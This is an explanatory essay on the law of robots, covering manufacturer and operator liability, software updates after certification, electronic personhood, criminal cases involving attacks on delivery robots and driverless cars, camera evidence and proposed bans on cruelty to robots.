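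In 2019, experts advising the European Commission suggested a stronger incentive to keep logs. If a maker fails to log data it should have logged, or refuses reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the missing data could have proved, unless the maker shows otherwise. A company would then gain nothing by failing to record data. Chinese rules on AI research have a similar aim. A 2025 article in Xinmin Evening News, a Shanghai newspaper, quotes a provision calling for logs clear enough to show at which stage something went wrong and who was responsible.

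### The owner who changes the software

An owner who removes a safety limit takes on much of the responsibility for any harm that follows. Under the European liability directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into use counts as its manufacturer. The original maker can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the robot.

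That defence is weaker if the change was easy to foresee. Suppose a humanoid's settings menu lets any teenager turn off its limit on touching people. A court could decide that the robot was defective from the start, because makers have to allow for foreseeable misuse. If the teenager had to break an encrypted lock, the maker would have a much better case. A log of every change to the safety software, including who made it and when, also protects an honest maker.

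Robot constitutions blur this distinction because owners can easily edit them and companies may advertise this as a feature. If a maker invites a hospital to write its own rules, it can hardly argue that a new rule was an unauthorised modification. A safer design would let owners add restrictions but allow only the maker to change a short list of prohibitions, such as the one on secret medication.

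### The update after the certificate

A certificate describes a robot as it was on the day of the test. Suppose a maker tests its robot on 1,000 dangerous scenes and the model fails 50. Six months later, the model's supplier sends an update that fails only 20 of the same scenes, but the old version handled 8 of those 20 correctly. The robot is now safer on average, but a person it hurts in one of those 8 situations would have been unharmed under the old version.

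Freezing the certified version avoids this problem but keeps the 38 failures that the update would have fixed. Under the European directive, a maker remains liable for defects in updates it supplies, and in another company's updates that it authorised or consented to. It can also be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety.

Makers should repeat the safety tests before each significant update and look at new failures as well as the average result. The Chinese guidelines similarly call for a fresh assessment after major changes, but somebody must still decide which changes are major. Changing a few words in a prompt can alter a robot's behaviour more than a new motor does, so a fixed set of test scenes would be a better guide than the size of the edit. If the robot behaves differently after a change in any scene involving serious injury, the maker should have to tell the certifier.

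### Dividing the blame

A hospital robot may have a body from one company, a model from another and a cloud service from a third, while the hospital decides what the robot is allowed to do. In an article on governing such systems, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun recommend allocating responsibility according to who actually has control. They would ask who chose the model, who set the robot's permissions, who could update or stop it remotely, and who holds the evidence needed to reconstruct what it did.

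These questions work well for contracts between companies, but they are hard for the resident with the scalded hand to answer, since she has no contract with the model supplier and may not know the supplier exists. European law therefore lets her claim the whole amount from any company liable for the defect and leaves the companies to divide it among themselves.

Suppose the resident's losses are €60,000, and the model supplier's eventual share is half, the robot maker's a third and the care home's a sixth. She can still collect all €60,000 from the maker, which then tries to recover €30,000 from the supplier and €10,000 from the care home. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the maker bears the €30,000 loss instead of the resident. This gives the maker a reason to choose a solvent supplier and to insist on access to its logs.

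The arrangement is hard on small robot makers, which may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company. A supplier's standard terms may forbid safety-critical use, and Google DeepMind's documentation for its robotics model warns users against it. Such a warning can help the supplier in a dispute with the maker, but it shouldn't reduce the resident's compensation, because she never agreed to it.

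An operator can also be responsible when the robot had no defect. If the manual required the care home to keep a staff member within reach while hot drinks were served, and the home left one nurse in charge of three floors, the claim against the home is for ordinary negligence.

### Why not hold the robot responsible?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the "status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This was one option for study in its resolution on robotics, alongside compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots.

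The same resolution stated that Asimov's laws must apply to designers, producers and operators, because the laws "cannot be converted into machine code". That reason is now outdated, since researchers have put the laws into working robot software and into a model's prompt. The conclusion that the laws must apply to people has held up better, because a court can summon a designer.

An electronic person would resemble a company, which is a legal person without a body or feelings and can own property, pay damages and be sued. A robot with its own fund could compensate a victim even if nobody could work out which engineer had made the mistake. Philosophers call that difficulty a responsibility gap. It arises when a machine causes harm that no individual intended or could reasonably have predicted.

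More than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields opposed the proposal in an open letter in 2018. They thought that it overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of legal personhood suited them. A company acts through directors, whom a court can question and sometimes punish, but a robot has no such person behind it unless the law holds its maker or owner responsible. In that case, making the robot a legal person as well adds nothing.

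The more practical objection is that a robot may not have enough money to compensate the person it injures. If a company gives each robot a fund of $50,000 and one causes an injury that needs $2 million of care, making the robot alone liable leaves the victim $1.95 million short. The company that designed the robot and took the profits keeps its assets. Under a rule like Florida's, the $100,000 of insurance is only a minimum, and the victim can still pursue the operator for the rest. Compulsory insurance provides the benefit that supporters of electronic personhood wanted without protecting the company from liability.

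Strict liability also closes much of the responsibility gap, because the victim doesn't have to identify a careless engineer. But it doesn't settle who deserves moral blame. Cheng and Zhang (2025) address that question in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance* and reject the view that an AI system's capacity to act makes it a moral person.

The European Parliament changed course in October 2020, when it stated in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Punishing a robot would also accomplish little. If a court ordered it destroyed, the maker could load the same software into another body.

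## Who answers when a person abuses a robot?

A person who damages or steals a robot can face criminal charges, but the legal victim is the owner. Other offences cover threats to public order or to people nearby, such as blocking a pavement or attacking a driverless car with passengers inside. No country seems to have made cruelty to a robot a crime in itself, so owners can generally beat their own robots without breaking the law.

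### The offences that police use

In April 2017 a man allegedly knocked over a 300-pound security robot outside the California offices of its maker, Knightscope. An employee held him until police arrived. Mountain View Voice reports that the man faced charges of prowling and being drunk in public, neither of which concerns robots.

Two years later a substitute teacher in Berkeley put a Kiwibot, a small delivery robot, in the boot of his car. According to Berkeleyside (2019), he freely admitted this and told police he disliked seeing the robots on the streets. Police arrested him on suspicion of felony grand theft.

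Attacks on self-driving cars can be crimes against people as well as property. In Chandler, Arizona, police arrested a man on suspicion of aggravated assault after he pointed a gun at a Waymo car with a safety driver inside. The charge would have been much the same if the driver had been in an ordinary van.

When the robot is the only target, the penalty depends largely on what the damage costs or what the robot is worth.

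| Offence | Threshold | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal mischief, Pennsylvania | Loss of more than $5,000 | 7 years |
| Criminal mischief, Pennsylvania | Loss of $500 or less | 90 days |
| Vandalism, California | Damage of $400 or more | 3 years |
| Grand theft, California | Property worth more than $950 | 3 years |
| Damage to property, South Korea | None | 3 years |

Somebody in Philadelphia who deliberately smashes a robot's $6,000 sensor could therefore face up to seven years in prison, but only up to 90 days if the same kick breaks a $300 plastic panel. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the robot appears to be in distress. Pennsylvania also applies its heaviest grade to damage that substantially interrupts a public service, such as transport or water. That might cover sabotage of a hospital's medicine robots, if a court agreed that they provide a public service.

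### Laws written for delivery robots

American states have passed laws for delivery robots, but these mainly regulate how companies operate them. Virginia passed the first in 2017, and 12 states had one when FindLaw described Pennsylvania's, from late 2020, as the most recent. Virginia gives a robot on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", and in Pennsylvania a robot "shall be regulated as a pedestrian".

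Classifying a robot as a "pedestrian" determines which traffic rules apply to it. The classification doesn't give the robot interests of its own, just as "vehicle" doesn't give a lorry any, so FindLaw overstates its significance by likening it to the beginnings of legal personhood.

States differ on how much a robot must give way to people. Under West Virginia's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers*, a robot must yield to pedestrians and may not unreasonably interfere with them. In Iowa, an operator who lets a robot obstruct a pedestrian's right of way commits a simple misdemeanour, a minor offence. Pennsylvania's law, which FedEx supported, allows robots to travel at 12 miles per hour with 550 pounds of cargo. The local magazine Grid called the law one of the most lax in the country and noted that Washington State limits cargo to 120 pounds.

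None of these provisions punishes anyone for kicking a robot, and none can punish a robot for bad conduct. FindLaw describes a robot called Dot that stayed at the scene of a SWAT operation after police ordered it to leave. A person who did the same could face arrest, but a robot has no criminal intent, so any penalty would have to fall on the people or company running it.

California legislators also focused on companies after trouble with driverless cars. In February 2024, people celebrating Chinese New Year in San Francisco burned a Waymo car. Insurance Journal's *California Lawmakers Call for Stricter Regulation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes two bills then under discussion, one of which would have let cities control permits for such cars. The bills' supporters were responding mainly to collisions, and arson was already a crime.

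### The arrest of Carolyn Marvin

Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, had been standing in front of delivery robots for months before police arrested her in Philadelphia on 14 October 2026. She was leaving a flu-shot appointment when she saw an Uber Eats robot and stepped into its path, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026). She said she had been there "quite a long time" when officers approached.

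*Philadelphia Is Holding the Line on Robot Resistance* (Dellinger, 2026) says that other people had called the police, who came in response to a report of criminal mischief. The officers asked Marvin to let the robot finish its delivery and arrested her when she repeatedly refused. She does not appear to have damaged anything, and they charged her with one count of disorderly conduct.

Marvin said she was protesting against companies that replace human couriers to increase their profits, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave her the right to do so on a public pavement. She planned to dispute the charge in court, according to *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026). "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did," she told CNN's Sottile. At the end of October she still intended to block more robots.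 No court seems to have ruled on the charge by early December.

Marvin has more rights than the robot, but that may not help her, because police might well have arrested her for stopping a human courier for as long. Her case is more likely to depend on what counts as disorderly conduct and how far the Constitution protects a protest that stops somebody else's delivery.

Under Pennsylvania's criminal code, a person commits disorderly conduct by doing one of four things while intending to cause public inconvenience, annoyance or alarm, or recklessly risking it. Marvin's standing still doesn't resemble three of them, which are fighting or threatening behaviour, unreasonable noise, and obscenity. The fourth is creating "a hazardous or physically offensive condition" through an act that serves no legitimate purpose. Marvin could argue that protest is a legitimate purpose and that a stationary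 robot endangers nobody. A prosecutor might answer that she left a 150-pound machine stuck on a busy pavement.

The maximum sentence is normally 90 days, but it rises to a year if the person continues after a reasonable warning. Marvin's repeated refusals could therefore count against her, although a prison sentence for what she did would be very surprising.

Her constitutional argument looks weaker than the one about the definition of the offence. The US Supreme Court strongly protects protest on pavements, but it said in *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) that demonstrators may not block a street and refuse to let people through. Governments can also restrict where and how people protest if the restrictions apply regardless of the message and leave people other good ways to express it. Marvin could walk beside the robot with a placard, but that wouldn't delay the delivery, and the delay is what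 got people's attention.

### Abuse and dissent

Marvin and the children in Osaka both blocked a robot's way, and the two incidents would look much the same on camera. But Marvin objected to the robot's effect on couriers, acted openly, and left the robot able to continue once she moved.

A political motive doesn't excuse damage. The men who slammed a robot onto the ground in Sacramento had a slogan, but the robot's owner still had to deal with the consequences. A person who stops a robot for a minute out of curiosity does no more harm than a protester who does the same. Police should therefore look first at the damage, the danger and the length of the delay, and a court can consider the motive afterwards.

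San Francisco's traffic-cone protests are a harder case. An anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel disabled driverless cars dozens of times by placing cones on them. The car can't move until someone removes the cone, according to an article published by the University of Washington. The cone does no damage, but a stopped car could strand a passenger or hold up an ambulance. A food-delivery robot can wait on a wide pavement with much less risk to anyone.

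People who object to delivery robots can also try to change the law. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a city council bill that would charge companies $1,000 for every robot delivery made along the pavement, which is enough to force the robots out of service in effect. But state law can prevent cities from restricting the robots. Florida's cities can't ban delivery robots or limit their number, according to the Miami Herald. Residents there have fewer ways to get a robot off their street, which is another reason for police to be patient with peaceful protesters.

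### The robot as witness

Many delivery robots use cameras to avoid people, and those cameras can also record an attack. After two men tried to steal a robot in Los Angeles, the delivery company Serve Robotics gave the robot's footage to the police. The news site 404 Media reported in 2023 that the men were convicted, and that emails showed the company wanted to work more closely with the police. Waymo says it normally requires a warrant or another valid legal request before handing over data.

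Companies may also prefer to keep an attack quiet. The New York Times reported in 2018 that a Waymo manager in Chandler showed a police officer video of a driver harassing one of the company's vans, but didn't let the police keep the video. The manager said the company was worried about disruption to its tests. A robot's owner often has the best evidence of an attack, so it can influence which attackers police pursue.

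That evidence may also help the person accused. Someone who kicked a robot might say that it had just run over her foot, so footage of the ten seconds before the kick would matter as much as footage of the kick. A company that reports an attack should have to preserve the earlier footage and give it to the defence as well as the police.

Most people the robots' cameras record have done nothing wrong. If a company had 100 robots that each passed 1,000 people a day, and somebody attacked one robot a week, the cameras would record passers-by 700,000 times for every attack. The Business Times describes delivery robots as "vacuuming up data".

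The Chicago lawsuits that Charles reports concern an unusually strict Illinois law on facial scans. A company generally needs written consent before it collects the geometry of a person's face. If it negligently scans people without that consent, a court can award each of them $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. At the lower rate, scanning 10,000 passers-by could cost the company $10 million. A robot moving at walking pace can't realistically collect signatures, but it could still record ordinary video of an attack without turning anyone's face into a searchable template.

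Some evidence doesn't require filming people. Police in Berkeley traced the missing Kiwibot to an apartment complex, then worked out which car it was in by making the robot move. A location signal can also help recover a stolen robot, and an impact sensor can show when somebody hit it, but neither identifies someone who kicks a robot over and walks away.

### Do cameras and prosecutions deter people?

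Nobody seems to have measured whether cameras or prosecutions reduce attacks on robots. The closest evidence is about ordinary security cameras. A 2019 review of 40 years of research, by Eric Piza and colleagues, found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The cameras worked best in car parks and had no clear effect on violent crime.

A robot's camera may deter thieves, but it is unlikely to deter people performing for an audience, such as the men in Sacramento who published the evidence against themselves. The arrest in Berkeley did not end hostility to Kiwibots there. Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* describes people vandalising and knocking over the robots on the university campus after a deployment in 2020. Without counts of such incidents before and after the arrest, nobody can tell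 whether it had any effect.

Criminologists generally find that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a longer sentence does. If that holds for robot abuse, a legislature would gain little by doubling the maximum penalty for breaking a robot. Quicker investigation might help more, but it would take police time away from other crimes, and few people would want that when the only losses are minor damage to a robot and a missing meal.

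### Should cruelty to a robot be a crime?

Unlike property law, Kate Darling's proposed ban on abusing social robots would also apply to owners who abuse their own robots. She suggested that a definition of "social robot" could start with a physical object that has some autonomy and is designed to interact socially with people and respond to mistreatment in a lifelike way. Under this definition, a manufacturer could exempt a robot from the ban by removing its lifelike responses to mistreatment, such as whimpering.

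Kamil Mamak, a legal scholar, proposed a narrower approach in *Should Violence Against Robots Be Banned?* (2022). He would prohibit violence against robots in public, on the grounds of public morality. The law already forbids some acts in public that it allows at home, such as going naked. A legislature could therefore adopt his ban without deciding whether robots have moral status.

The two proposals would have different results, and a legislature would have to settle several cases that neither resolves clearly.

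| Act | Property law | Ban on cruelty to social robots | Ban on public violence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger smashes a delivery robot in the street | Crime | Probably not covered | Crime |
| An owner beats a robot dog in a locked garage | Legal | Crime | Legal |
| The same owner beats it in a playground | Legal | Crime | Crime |
| An engineer kicks a robot dog to test its balance and posts the video | Legal | Needs an exemption | Depends on whether a video counts as public |
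| An artist destroys a humanoid on stage | Legal if the artist owns it | Needs an exemption | Needs an exemption |

The most obvious objection is that a robot that can't feel is not a victim. Mamak can reply that public nudity has no particular victim either. But his ban would add little in practice, because the well-known public attacks were on other people's robots, and property law already covers those. The main new offender would be someone who beats their own robot in public. Darling's ban would reach more people, but it depends more on spillover, for which the evidence is weak.

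A second objection is that "lifelike" is too vague, because it is a matter of degree and people need to know in advance what could send them to prison. A whimpering toy dinosaur seems to qualify, but a vacuum cleaner with a cartoon face that says "ouch" when it hits a wall is harder to classify. A regulator could publish a list of protected models, which would be clear but soon out of date. Animal-protection laws also have disputed boundaries, but new robot models appear much more often than new kinds of animal.

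Free speech is probably the hardest problem for laws against robot abuse in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) that the First Amendment protects burning an American flag in protest, and that a government can't ban expression merely because people find it offensive. Someone who buys a humanoid and smashes it outside an AI company's offices could make a similar argument. A neutral safety rule about flying metal would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but a law that punished the protester for showing contempt for lifelike machines might not. Videos of robot abuse raise a related problem, because in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) the court struck down a broad federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty, even though the cruelty itself remained a crime.

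Even if these objections hold, police may be able to use existing public-order laws against a man who terrifies children in a playground by beating a screaming robot dog, just as they could if he were smashing up his own pram. A court would then have to consider what he did to the children, but not whether the dog was lifelike enough.

### Rules that a company can set

A private company can forbid cruelty that the law allows, because its customers have to accept its terms. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. The ban took effect on 12 November. Business Standard reported that it applies only in extreme cases. It doesn't cover ordinary frustration or dark themes in fiction or research.

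The exemptions matter because cruelty is hard to identify from a transcript. A novelist writing a torture scene, a researcher testing how a model responds to threats and a person who enjoys tormenting it may all type similar sentences. The word "sustained" helps because a reviewer can look at a pattern of use instead of a single session.

A provider can enforce a rule like this by warning a user, restricting the account or closing it. This is much easier than prosecution, because the conversation is on the provider's own service and nobody has to prove a crime. The sanction is also much milder, since someone who loses an account may be able to open another or use a different company's model.

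The same rule is much harder to apply to a robot. Suppose a hotel runs a robot on a provider's AI model, and the manager, a guest and a passer-by all abuse it. The provider can act against the hotel, which has accepted its terms. The guest has an agreement only with the hotel, which can tell the guest to stop or leave. The passer-by has agreed to nothing, and a notice on the robot that anyone who approaches it accepts the terms would be unlikely to change that.

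If a passer-by abused the hotel's robot and the model's provider responded by closing the hotel's account, it would punish the robot's owner and might disable the robot. The provider might not even learn about the abuse, because the model receives information about a kick only if the robot's software reports it. A person could speak politely to the robot while sawing off its arm, and the conversation would look harmless. Criminal law has the opposite gap, because it covers damage to the arm but usually not hours of insults.

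A delivery company could suspend the accounts of customers who attack its robots. This might deter a regular customer, but the company would first have to match the attacker to an account. Doing that from the robot's video would probably require facial recognition, which would mean scanning the faces of people who had never touched a robot.
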